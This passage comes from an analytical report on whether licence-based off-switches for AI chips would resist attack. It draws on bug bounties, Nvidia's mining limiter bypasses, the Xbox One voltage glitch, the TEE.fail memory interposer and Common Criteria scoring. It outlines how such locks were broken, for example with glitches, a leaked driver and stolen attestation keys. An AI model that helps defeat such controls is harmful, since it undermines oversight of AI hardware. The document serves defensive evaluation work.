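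More than 580 researchers found ten vulnerabilities in over 13,000 hours of work, seven of them critical and three high-severity, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021). Most of the critical ones arose from interactions between the hardware, firmware and operating system. The teams fixed four vulnerabilities during the programme and had the researchers confirm the repairs, although the number is three on DARPA's programme page.

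DARPA concluded that the bounty had proved the value of its designs, and some evidence supports this. The organisers had installed programs with flaws that an attacker could exploit on an ordinary processor. These programs served as a rough positive control, and most of the reports did not involve them.

The hours average only about 22 per researcher, and about 1,300 per vulnerability. Muench worked on his attack for months, so many people spending a few days each may never find a flaw of that kind. A maker of AI chips could use DARPA's method to test its licence firmware before production, but the result would not show whether the chip could withstand physical attacks by its owner.

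### How much an unclaimed prize should reassure anyone

The RP2350 chip already contained all five weaknesses during the first month of the challenge, when nobody claimed the prize, so a buyer would have been wrong to treat that month as evidence of security.

Let $q$ be the probability, before the challenge, that a practical attack exists, and $d$ the probability that the contestants would find and report it in the time allowed. If nobody claims the prize, the probability that an attack exists falls to

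$$P = \frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

Suppose $q$ is 80%. An unclaimed prize lowers the probability to 78% if the contest had a 10% chance of finding the attack, and to 29% if it had a 90% chance. An announcement that nobody won therefore means little without some estimate of $d$, which depends on how hard capable people tried.

The size of the prize affects how hard contestants try. Suppose a specialist who charges $100 an hour thinks he has a 20% chance of winning $20,000. His expected winnings are $4,000, which would pay for 40 hours of his time. Many contestants also work for enjoyment or reputation, and the RP2350 winners clearly worked more than 40 hours. But one reader of the company's last update on the second challenge commented that the bounty was far too low to attract people with the necessary skill.

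An attacker may also be able to earn more elsewhere than the prize offers. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case would be worth $72 million, 3,600 times Raspberry Pi's prize. Someone who could unlock them would have a strong reason to sell the method to the smuggler instead of claiming a prize. State laboratories are even less likely to enter, since they would lose the use of an attack by reporting it.

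The cost of samples also matters. A contestant can ruin 20 RP2350s for $22, but 20 AI chips would cost $600,000 at the assumed price of $30,000 each. The manufacturer would have to lend out chips or put the security module on a cheap test chip. A test chip would be good for finding mistakes in the licence check, but it would not have the AI chip's power supply, cooling or circuit board, so glitches might succeed at quite different rates.

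Documentation can save contestants months. Courdesses found his target by studying the published start-up code, whereas Cullen had to examine the bought-in memory under a microscope and search through datasheets and patents. If a manufacturer kept all its code secret, a prize might go unclaimed because of the secrecy rather than the strength of the design, and a state that stole the code would not face the same obstacle.

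The lack of a reported attack is stronger evidence when the attack would have been easy to look for. Keysight points out that all five RP2350 attacks needed hardware, which suggests that the chip has no obvious software flaw. Anyone could read the start-up code for free, and a software attack would have been the cheapest way to win, so the inference is reasonable, though weaker than a proof.

The five successful attacks were all different, which is weak evidence that more weaknesses existed. If there had been only five weaknesses and each finder had found one at random, the chance of five different results would have been under 4%. With ten weaknesses it would have been 30%, and with fifty, 81%. The evidence is weak because the finders used different equipment, so they did not choose at random. Ledger Donjon's later success also suggests that more weaknesses remained.

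### A prize for breaking an off-switch

A challenge for a licensed AI chip would need two prizes, one for running the chip after its licence expired and one for stopping a chip whose licence was valid. The organisers should pay for partial results as well. Raspberry Pi asked contestants in its second challenge to report any leak they found, even without a complete attack, because the challenge was meant to improve the code.

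To estimate $d$, the organisers could hide a known flaw in some of the samples, about as hard to find as the flaws they were worried about. If nobody found it, they would know that the search had been too weak to provide much evidence about the real design. They should also publish the number of serious contestants, the hours they spent, the samples they used and the attacks the rules excluded.

When to publish is harder to settle. Replying to a reader worried that the results would help criminals, Eben Upton, the head of Raspberry Pi, agreed that the best policy might change as more vulnerable devices came into use. A published attack on an off-switch could unlock every smuggled chip of that model, and the owners would refuse any update that fixed the flaw. The manufacturer would do better to hold the contest on early samples, before it sells the chip. It could then still correct the circuit,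 and it could publish the attack while nobody had a chip to unlock.

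## What happened to hardware locks in products on the market

Raspberry Pi's contests ran for months, but a lock in a commercial product may face attackers for ten years or more. Nobody controls these attacks as a laboratory would or counts the failed attempts, but the attackers are real owners with their own reasons to break the lock.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent for an off-switch in AI chips comes from Nvidia. In early 2021, people were buying graphics cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then rewarded people for running repetitive calculations on their computers, and gamers could hardly find a card. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and do it at about half speed. Miners could buy a separate line of Nvidia cards. The detection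 was partly in the driver, the software through which a computer operates its graphics card.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. Nvidia claimed that users could not remove the card's mining limit because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. Despite that headline, the first break that independent testers confirmed came from Nvidia itself. Less than three weeks after the launch, it released driver 470.05, which lacked part of the code for slowing mining. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that two technology websites tried the driver and found that the card mined at full speed. Nvidia's spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo confirmed the mistake in TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining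 by mistake?*, saying that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development".

Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and the copies kept working because the card accepted any driver with a genuine Nvidia signature and this one had no expiry date. Every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had included the limit, so miners could not have gone back to an older version to avoid it. The damage was only partial, because some of the driver's other checks still worked and large mining operations mostly used Linux, while this driver was for Windows. Smith estimated that a card without the limit made a profit of about $5 a day, so the limit cost an owner of 1,000 cards roughly $2,500 a day.

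The signature check worked as designed. A laboratory could have attacked the card for months and might have found no flaw, because the weakness was in how Nvidia decided what to sign. A maker of licensed AI chips could make the same mistake by signing one internal firmware version that skips the licence check. To guard against this, the maker could test every release on a chip with an expired licence before signing the release, and give development versions an expiry date. In Petrie's later design, the licence check is part of the circuit, so no driver or firmware release could leave it out.

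Nvidia released a fix in May. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (Smith, 2021) describes revised cards whose firmware refused drivers below a minimum version, a form of rollback protection. For most of the new cards the minimum was 466.71. The faulty driver had a higher number, so this rule alone would not have blocked it, and Nvidia presumably changed something else. The company also extended the Ethereum limit to newly made cards of three higher-end models, but cards already sold kept their old firmware.

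The table shows how much of their full mining speed owners could get at each stage.

| Date | Event | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the limit on the RTX 3060 | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases driver 470.05 by mistake | 100% on the RTX 3060 in some configurations |
| May 2021 | Nvidia ships revised cards | About 50% |
| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner gets around part of the limit | 68–70% |
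| May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash releases a full unlock | 100% on most limited models |
| Shortly afterwards | NiceHash unlocks the two models with a newer limit | 90% |
| October 2022 | Nvidia drops the limit from its driver | 100% |

The revised limit lasted about three months before the first partial bypass and just under a year before the full one. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reports the partial bypass. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports that outsiders verified the full unlock. The 90% figure for the newer limit is NiceHash's own claim, reported in Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022). All of these bypasses were programs that any miner could download, so each one spread to other cards with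 almost no extra work.

Some miners got around the limit without breaking it by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the same time, which used the idle part of the card. This kind of evasion is a risk for any lock that has to detect forbidden work. A licence that counts all operations avoids that risk, but it doesn't distinguish harmless work from harmful work either.

In early 2022 the group Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia, offered a bypass for sale and demanded that the company remove its limit on mining itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer* points out that a group with a working bypass would have had little reason to make that demand. The group claimed to have a terabyte of files, including material on Falcon, a small controller in Nvidia's GPUs whose jobs include security. No report links the theft to NiceHash's unlock a few months later,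 but the theft does show that a manufacturer shouldn't count on keeping its design secret.

Ethereum stopped using GPUs on 15 September 2022. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that Nvidia removed the limit about a month later without mentioning it in the driver's release notes. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a journalist's test of an RTX 3080 Ti on a similar currency, in which its speed rose from 75 to 103 million calculations a second with the new driver. Removing a 50% limit should have doubled the speed, but it rose by only 37%, probably because the mining program was already getting around part of the limit on the old driver.

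False alarms seem to have been rare. Smith had never seen the limit slow down any other kind of work, and noted that Ethereum mining uses a card's memory in a very distinctive way. AI training that a regulator wanted to forbid would look much more like permitted training than mining looks like other work.

The miners resembled people who would evade an off-switch for profit, but the lock was weaker than the proposed ones. Part of it ran on the owner's computer, and it failed open, meaning that a card ran at full speed unless it detected mining. The case is evidence against enforcing a licence through drivers and firmware, but much weaker evidence about security blocks built into the chip.

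### The Xbox One

Console makers lock their machines mainly to prevent piracy, and owners have attacked these locks for as long as consoles have existed. Chen (2019), one of the Xbox One's security engineers, said in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. The Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had by then lasted nearly six years.

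The security of Microsoft's first Xbox lasted less than three months. It relied on a secret 512-byte start-up program inside one of the console's chips. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware researcher, read the program by intercepting data on the connection between that chip and the next, according to RET2 Systems' *JTAG Hacking the Original Xbox in 2023* (2023). A reset attack later defeated the Xbox 360's security.

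Microsoft made most of the Xbox One's software replaceable. *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Thinkst's summary of a conference talk, explains that the system protected each layer separately and kept changing the keys, so someone who broke one version could not decrypt or run later updates and games. Console owners had a reason to update because they wanted new games. An owner of smuggled AI chips would have no such reason unless the chips needed a new licence that only updated firmware could use.

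Microsoft could not replace the Xbox One's boot ROM, the first program the console runs, because it is part of the silicon. Its working code is only about 19 kilobytes long. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* (2026) lists the defences engineers added to protect it: two separate signatures, memory isolation, error checks on instructions, random delays and disabled debugging connections.

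In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that two voltage glitches could defeat the Xbox One's security. The first stopped the security processor from turning on its memory isolation, and the second diverted the processor to data he had supplied. He could then run his own code at every level and decrypt the console's firmware. The debugging connections were off, so he had to build instruments to infer the processor's progress from outside signals (Schneier 2026, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*). These signals also helped him time his glitches despite the random delays.

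Each glitch worked about 1% of the time, and Semiconductor Engineering puts the rate of both working together at about one in 10,000. That figure appears to be the product of the two rates, not a separate measurement, so the true rate could differ. The experiments on AMD's server processors took three seconds per attempt. At that pace, 10,000 attempts would take a little over eight hours. Finding settings that worked took much longer, up to millions of restarts.

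The attack works only on the model launched in 2013, not the later Xbox One S or One X, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026). It also requires several hardware modifications to each console. No software update can fix the flaw in existing machines. In a comment under *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a reader reports Gaasedelen saying that later Xbox chips have more protection against glitches, but nobody appears to have published an attempt to attack them. TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* (2026) mentions speculation that someone will build the attack into a modchip.

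The lock succeeded by Microsoft's standards because it outlasted the period when people were buying the console. If a lock on an AI chip held for 12 years, the chip would be obsolete before anyone unlocked it. But the Xbox One may have lasted partly because fewer people wanted to break it. Commenters in the same discussion noted that Microsoft let owners register a console for development and run their own programs on it, which removed one of the usual motives for breaking the lock. Smugglers would also have more to gain than pirates, since unlocking an AI chip yields a machine worth tens of thousands of dollars, while unlocking a console yields some free games.

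### Devices on the memory bus of cloud servers

More than twenty years after Huang's attack on the first Xbox, researchers used the same basic idea against cloud servers that use confidential computing. This technology lets a customer rent a server without trusting the company that runs it. The processor creates a protected area, encrypts the data it sends to memory, and signs an attestation that the customer's program is running there. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs.

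In 2025 three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, defeated these protections with an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. Intel (2025) states that the first two applied to its third-generation Xeon server processors, which use the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, followed within weeks and worked on the fourth and fifth generations and the Xeon 6, which use DDR5. It also worked on AMD's SEV-SNP with an additional protection, Ciphertext Hiding, enabled.

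The device reads only encrypted data, but SC Media explains that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same location always looks the same when encrypted. If a location holds either "yes" or "no", an attacker who has seen the encrypted form of each can recognise them later. With enough observations, attackers can build a dictionary for data that has few possible values, and the researchers used this method to recover secret keys.

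The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. According to an account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attack takes about three minutes and also requires control of the server's operating system. The server's owner already has both physical access and that control.

Some of the stolen keys were attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's system still rated as trustworthy. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) and SecurityWeek report that the researchers used these keys to run AI work without protection on Nvidia GPUs while the checks for Nvidia's confidential computing still passed. The keys came from the Intel and AMD processors beside the GPUs, and neither account describes anyone extracting a key from a GPU.

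Intel says its products are not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind, and neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. That position is reasonable for a cloud company with guards and locked doors, though *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* argues that companies selling services based on these features often promise more. It is a serious problem for an off-switch, because a licence issuer that relied on such an attestation to renew licences would be trusting a product whose maker explicitly does not defend it against physical attacks by its owner.

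The attack would not transfer directly to an AI chip's own memory, because the H100 and similar chips have their main memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer. A security module could also keep its counter and keys on the chip. Designs that leave part of the check to the server's ordinary processor would remain at risk. An issuer could limit the damage by tying each licence to one GPU's own key, and by watching for a single server key being used to attest an implausible number of machines.

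### Trains that stopped after a repair

In these three cases the lock failed to restrain an owner, but in a Polish dispute the equipment stopped working although its owner had every right to use it. Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023) reports that trains made by Newag began failing after maintenance as far back as 2021. SPS, the independent workshop that had serviced them, could not get them to move again. It faced a contractual penalty of several thousand zlotys a day and hired Dragon Sector, a group of security specialists.

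RAILTARGET reports that the specialists got the first train running shortly before the operator, Lower Silesian Railways, could have cancelled SPS's contract. They then spent several months reading the software in the trains' control computers. According to Railway Supply, one of them told the news site Onet that an early version immobilised any train that had stood still for more than ten days, including trains parked in the operator's own sheds. Later trains had a list of locations where the software would immobilise them, including SPS's workshop, others like it, and one that was still under construction.

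Newag denies having locked the trains, but 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* describes ample evidence that it did. According to RAILTARGET, Newag had attributed the stoppages to a "safety system" that appeared nowhere in 20,000 pages of documentation. Newag also demanded that the repaired trains be taken out of service, arguing that hacked trains might be unsafe. Dragon Sector replied that it had not altered the software and that nobody could update it remotely, according to Railway Technology. Newag has sued SPS and Dragon Sector for €1.37 million, and SPS was preparing a counterclaim when Krechetov and Savenkova wrote *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. Poland's competition authority and prosecutors have also taken up the matter.

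This case is evidence about manufacturers. It doesn't show how hard an AI chip would be to attack, because a train's control computer has little in common with one. If Dragon Sector is right, a company that controlled the firmware added a stop that its customers had not agreed to, and about two years passed between the first failures and the public explanation. Nothing in the documentation would have given a tester a reason to leave a train standing for eleven days.

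Tests for false stops should therefore include rare but legitimate events, such as long storage, a move to another building, a change of owner or a repair by another company. But testers can try only the conditions they think of. The Polish specialists found the list of locations by reading the software, and a buyer of AI chips could do the same only if the manufacturer let them see the firmware.

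### The cases compared

| Product and purpose of the lock | Attackers' motive and access | Time to the first known break | Spread to other units | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia graphics cards: discourage Ethereum mining | Profit; full control of card and computer | Under three weeks, by Nvidia's own driver; about three months for the revised limit | By download | Revised new cards, then dropped the limit |
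| Xbox One: prevent piracy and cheating | Research, piracy, own software; console on a bench | About 12 years | 2013 model only, with modifications to each console | None possible in software; later models reportedly have more defences |
| Intel and AMD servers: protect customers' data from the operator | Theft of data or false attestation; physical access and control of the operating system | Weeks from the DDR4 attacks to the first on DDR5 | Device needed at each server attacked, but a stolen key works elsewhere | Physical attacks declared out of scope |
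| Newag trains: immobilise trains serviced by other workshops, according to Dragon Sector | Get the trains back into service; full access to the control computers | About two years from the first failures to public exposure | Several trains | Denial and a lawsuit |

The times in the table have different starting points. The Xbox One's 12 years run from its launch, while the servers' few weeks run from one attack to the next. All are upper limits, since someone may have broken a lock earlier without disclosing it.

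### Which breaks become known

These cases are not a fair sample of locks, because each became known through a failure. Suppose manufacturers sell 100 products with hardware locks. Attackers try to break 50 of the locks, succeed with 30 and publish 15 of those breaks. They have then broken 60% of the locks they tried. A reader who counts only the published cases would overestimate that rate at 100%, and one who divides the published breaks by all 100 products would underestimate it at 15%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones.

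Whether a break becomes public depends a good deal on how the attacker profits. NiceHash used its unlock to attract miners, so it had to announce the unlock. Researchers build their careers on such results, so Gaasedelen gave a talk and the TEE.fail researchers published a paper. Smugglers and intelligence services have no such reason to publish. Legal threats like Newag's may also deter some people from publishing.

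Well-known cases can also distort research. *A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) objects that papers proposing new ways to detect circuit board tampering keep citing the same few stories, including console modchips, and rarely discuss implementation errors or the design of the whole system. Nvidia's driver mistake was an implementation error and required no tampering.

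A long period without a break is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The Xbox One went 12 years without one, but even if attackers had tried equally hard every year, its yearly risk could still be as high as about 22%, using the same 95% limit as for failed glitches earlier. The millions of consoles do not improve the estimate much, because they share one design.

Chen's claim about consoles is more useful than most field evidence, even though it came from a manufacturer's employee, because it covers every product of one type, not only the ones that failed. Researchers could do the same for other locks by listing all the products of a type before looking up what happened to them. For each product, they would record how much a break was worth, who had tried and when the last serious attempt took place. They would list products that nobody had seriously attacked separately, and would not count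 them as locks that had held.

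## How certification laboratories rate attacks

It took 12 years on the market to show how strong the Xbox One's lock was. A regulator deciding whether to trust a new off-switch can't wait that long, and would probably ask an independent laboratory to attack the chip first. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals already send their products to laboratories for this kind of testing, and the laboratories that test smartcards score every successful attack in points.

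### A test with a boundary and a pass mark

Most smartcard chips go through Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. According to certification reports from BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the manufacturer or a distributor starts the process as its sponsor. A recognised laboratory then evaluates the product, and a certification body such as BSI issues the certificate. For example, BSI (2026) certified an Infineon security chip that the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik had evaluated.

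Before testing starts, the sponsor defines which parts the laboratory will examine, what they must protect and how customers will configure them. Criminals and independent researchers don't have to stay within these limits. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2024) list routes open to them, including phishing, running the device in an uncertified configuration, and attacking the manufacturer's offices or production line. Evaluators do not test these routes, though the process includes separate audits of the sites where the chip is designed and made. However, evaluators see confidential design documents and may receive special samples.

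The evaluator's time is also limited. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives an expected time of about three person-months for testing a new chip at the highest level, once the paper analysis is finished. Evaluators therefore don't have to complete every attack. If an experiment reveals part of a key, they can estimate what it would take to get the rest. PSA Certified (2022), a scheme for chips in internet-connected devices, also fixes the laboratory's time. Muench needed several months for a single attack on the RP2350, so a laboratory could easily run out of time before finding one like it.

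### How the points work

Common Criteria grades vulnerability analysis from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. For smartcards, evaluators decide the grade by scoring the attack potential of each attack that works. They score each attack twice, once for finding and demonstrating it and once for repeating it on another sample, then add the two scores. For the second score, they assume that a different person repeats the attack using the finder's written instructions.

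The table gives the points from the draft of version 2 that ENISA published in February 2025.

| Factor | Level | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (only if measurements justify the estimate) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
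| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted (shared under a confidentiality agreement) | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive (held by particular teams) | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical (strict need to know) | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (known to a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
| Samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
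| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard (up to €10,000) | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised (€10,000 to €200,000) | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke (over €200,000) | 5 | 6 |
| | Several bespoke types | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

An open sample is a chip on which the evaluator can run any test software, sometimes with protections turned off. The same scale applies to samples whose secret keys the evaluator knows. The prices are a guide, and evaluators also consider how easily an attacker could obtain or rent each tool.

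A total of 16 to 20 points means that the chip resists attackers with "Basic" potential, 21 to 24 means "Enhanced-Basic", 25 to 30 means "Moderate", and 31 or more means "High". AVA_VAN.4 requires resistance to Moderate attackers and AVA_VAN.5, the top level, requires resistance to High ones, so a chip fails AVA_VAN.5 if a single attack on it is worth 30 points. If any factor is "not practical", the attack counts as High regardless of its other points.

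### Scoring a glitch on a licence check

Suppose an electromagnetic pulse can make an AI chip's security module accept an expired licence. An expert with only public information needs two months and 40 chips to find the attack. A technician following the expert's instructions then takes three days to unlock another chip. Both use specialised equipment. These figures are invented.

The table compares this with two easier versions. In the first, the expert gets open samples from the manufacturer under a confidentiality agreement, finds the weak spot in three weeks and uses five ordinary chips. In the second, somebody has posted the design documents on the internet, and the expert needs three weeks and 20 chips. Repeating the attack takes the same effort in all three versions.

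| Factor | Finding it without inside help | Finding it with open samples | Finding it with leaked documents | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Expertise | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Open samples | 0 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Subtotal | 15 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Total with repeating | **25** | **23** | **22** | |

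Without inside help, the attack scores 25, so the chip would barely reach AVA_VAN.4 and would not reach AVA_VAN.5. If the attacker had open samples or leaked documents, the chip would reach neither level.

Open samples save the attacker time and chips, but the difficulty of getting them adds points. Evaluators normally calculate the score with and without them and use the lower total. If the manufacturer gave open samples only to a few approved organisations, they would add 5 points instead of 2, bringing the score for the attack that uses them to 26. The chip's rating would then be 25, the score for the attack without inside help. Design documents similarly add 4 points while only particular teams hold them, and the attack that uses them scores 26. Once they are on the internet they add nothing, so a leak would lower the chip's rating from 25 to 22 without any change to the chip.

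The type of glitch also affects the score. ENISA classes equipment for electrical glitches as standard, so the first version would score 21 instead of 25 if a voltage glitch worked as well as the electromagnetic pulse.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

If the finder built the attack into a modchip that a layman could fit within an hour using standard tools, repeating it would score only 2 points and the total would fall from 25 to 17. If the finder instead extracted a master key shared by every chip, repeating the attack would score nothing, because the instructions could include the key. The total would then be 15, which is too low for any rating. AMD's microcode flaw was of this type.

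An attack that is hard to find but easy to repeat is a problem for an off-switch. Suppose that finding an attack took more than four months and required experts in several fields, documents known to a few individuals, over 100 samples and several types of bespoke equipment. That would score 6 + 7 + 9 + 3 + 7 = 32, so the chip would still count as resistant to High attackers even if the result were a program that anyone could download. An owner with thousands of chips cares mostly about how hard an attack is to repeat, and a certificate that gives only the level doesn't show this.

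ENISA separates the two scores because smartcard users need to know what happens once instructions for an attack are on the internet, but it still adds them together for the final rating. It also acknowledges that rival criminals may not share their instructions, in which case each group would have to find the attack itself.

Parts of the scale don't suit AI chips. Using fewer than ten samples scores zero points, even though nine AI chips would cost $270,000 at the $30,000 apiece assumed earlier. For a chip made in the hundreds of thousands, an attack that takes 2,000 samples to find is rated not practical. That many AI chips would cost about $60 million, which the billion-dollar covert project in Petrie's threat model could afford.

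Scores also go out of date. If a tool that cost over €200,000 becomes available for under €10,000, an attack that uses it for both phases can lose eight points. Courdesses showed with his home-built laser how far such prices can fall. The group that maintains the tables revises them as equipment improves, but the revisions don't change the chips already in data centres.

### The European scheme since December 2025

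EU countries now certify products through the EUCC, a scheme based on Common Criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) updated the scheme so that version 2 of the smartcard scoring document applies to certifications that begin on or after 29 December 2025. ENISA's web page for that document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists the final text, dated 16 December 2025.

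The regulation also changes what happens after certification. A repair for an exploitable flaw counts as a major change, so the laboratory has to evaluate the product again. If the product stays the same but the threats change, the certification body can order a reassessment, and it must withdraw the certificate if the product fails. An off-switch would need both rules, but the first would delay certified repairs. After a flaw became public, the repaired firmware would have no certificate until it passed the new evaluation. A licence issuer that accepted only certified firmware would require owners to keep running the flawed version until then.

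The EU will also publish each product's security target, the document in which the sponsor defines what the laboratory tests. This helps buyers because laboratories may have examined very different parts of two chips at the same level.

### What FIPS 140-3 and payment standards would add

FIPS 140-3 is the current US government standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that encrypt data and protect keys. It has four levels and takes its technical requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. A module has to meet every requirement for its level, and the standard doesn't use attack points. The government scheduled certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list in September 2026.

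At Level 3, a module can have circuits that shut it down or erase its secrets when the voltage or temperature leaves the normal range, or the laboratory can test it outside that range to confirm that it stays secure. Level 4 makes the protective circuits compulsory and also requires protection against deliberately induced faults. The voltage and temperature tests are useful for an off-switch, but a module that shuts down when its supply voltage drops gradually may still fail to detect a very short glitch, as the RP2350's detectors sometimes did.

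The main standard for payment terminals is PCI PTS, from a council that the card companies founded. It covers devices on which customers enter their PINs. Laboratories check that a terminal erases its keys if someone opens it, and they score attacks in points, much as smartcard laboratories do. PCI PTS sets a minimum score for carrying out an attack as well as for the total. An off-switch standard could benefit from the same rule, because a lock that was hard to break the first time but trivial to break again would fail. The EU scheme has its own certification process for terminals, and the European Commission recommends six evaluation profiles for them.

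| Method | What it would test in a disable path | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, smartcard rules | Glitches, key extraction, software attacks and counter rollback in the security module | Computing circuits outside the chosen boundary; false stops |
| FIPS 140-3 | Cryptography, self-tests, firmware loading, erasure of secrets; voltage and temperature at Levels 3 and 4 | Errors in the licence rules; computing circuits that ignore the module |
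| PCI PTS | The enclosure's response to tampering and the protection of keys | Whether erasing the keys stops the chip computing |

The smartcard rules most closely match the attacks described earlier. ENISA warns that a disturbance while a chip updates a permanent counter can leave a weakly stored value that an attacker can later roll back. In a disable path, this could make a used licence look new.

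A security module could pass under any of the three methods without the evaluation establishing that it controls all the useful computation. For example, the module might correctly reject every expired licence while a tenth of the arithmetic circuits run without its permission. It would deserve its certificate, but the owner would still have a tenth of a working AI chip. A Common Criteria sponsor could avoid this by including the computing circuits in the security target, but that would add much more circuitry to the evaluation. The problem hardly arises with a payment terminal, because it can't take payments without its keys. An AI chip doesn't need keys to multiply numbers, so erasing its keys stops it only if the designers have made its circuits depend on them.

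An evaluation could also miss false stops. A smartcard that destroys itself under attack has protected its secrets, and the bank can send the customer another. For an AI chip, the evaluator would also have to find out how easily an intruder could trigger that response.

### The flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

Infineon makes secure elements, small chips that protect keys in products such as identity cards, computers and login devices. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) shows how to extract a signing key from some of these chips. Roche, a researcher at the French security company NinjaLab, estimates that the flaw existed for more than 14 years and went unnoticed through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

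The flaw was in Infineon's code for ECDSA, a common signature method. For each signature, the chip chooses a secret random number and calculates its inverse. The calculation time varied slightly with the number, and Roche could measure the variation from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had disguised the secret number by multiplying it by another random number, but that one was only 32 bits long, so a computer could try all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker who knows the secret number can calculate the signing key.

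The attack needed a few minutes of measurements with physical access to the chip, then about 24 hours of calculation. Roche thinks more engineering could reduce the calculation to under an hour. He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a device for logging in to websites. The fix is to use a much longer disguising number.

Roche first worked out how the code behaved on a Feitian smartcard, which had a similar Infineon chip and accepted outside software. The scoring rules call such a card a sibling product, because an attacker can use it in place of an open sample. It adds 2 points if the card is publicly available but nobody knows that it can serve this purpose. With that and some assumptions about the other factors, the attack scores roughly 24, with 15 for finding it and 9 for repeating it. The exact total is debatable, but it is probably well below the 31 required for AVA_VAN.5.

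Unlike Roche, the evaluators could read the source code, but they had less time for each chip. His project was spread over two years, with long pauses. Still, time alone is unlikely to explain so many misses. If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would be under 2%.

The evaluations were probably far from independent. The chips came from four families that shared much of the same code, and many certificates were renewals for an earlier chip. Researchers had also thought this method of calculating inverses was safe, and Roche knew of no earlier attack on it. Laboratories must consider a catalogue of known attacks. The rules also encourage them to look for new ones, but they are unlikely to start with a method that has no published attack. The eighty certificates may therefore represent only a few separate searches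 of that code.

### What Infineon and the certifiers answered

Roche informed Infineon and the French and German authorities in April 2024, and by July Infineon had a working repair. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that all its security chips were affected. It offered him a repaired chip to test, but he declined because he couldn't see the source code and thought the evaluation laboratories were better placed to check the repair. When he published in September, the repaired code had not yet passed an evaluation, as far as NinjaLab knew. Most chips already in use could not receive the repair.

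BSI said that German government identity documents do not use the vulnerable combination of chip and code, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. It later told heise online that it had issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with repaired software and was still analysing other products (*EUCLEAK*). BSI does not explain in either report why the earlier evaluations missed the flaw.

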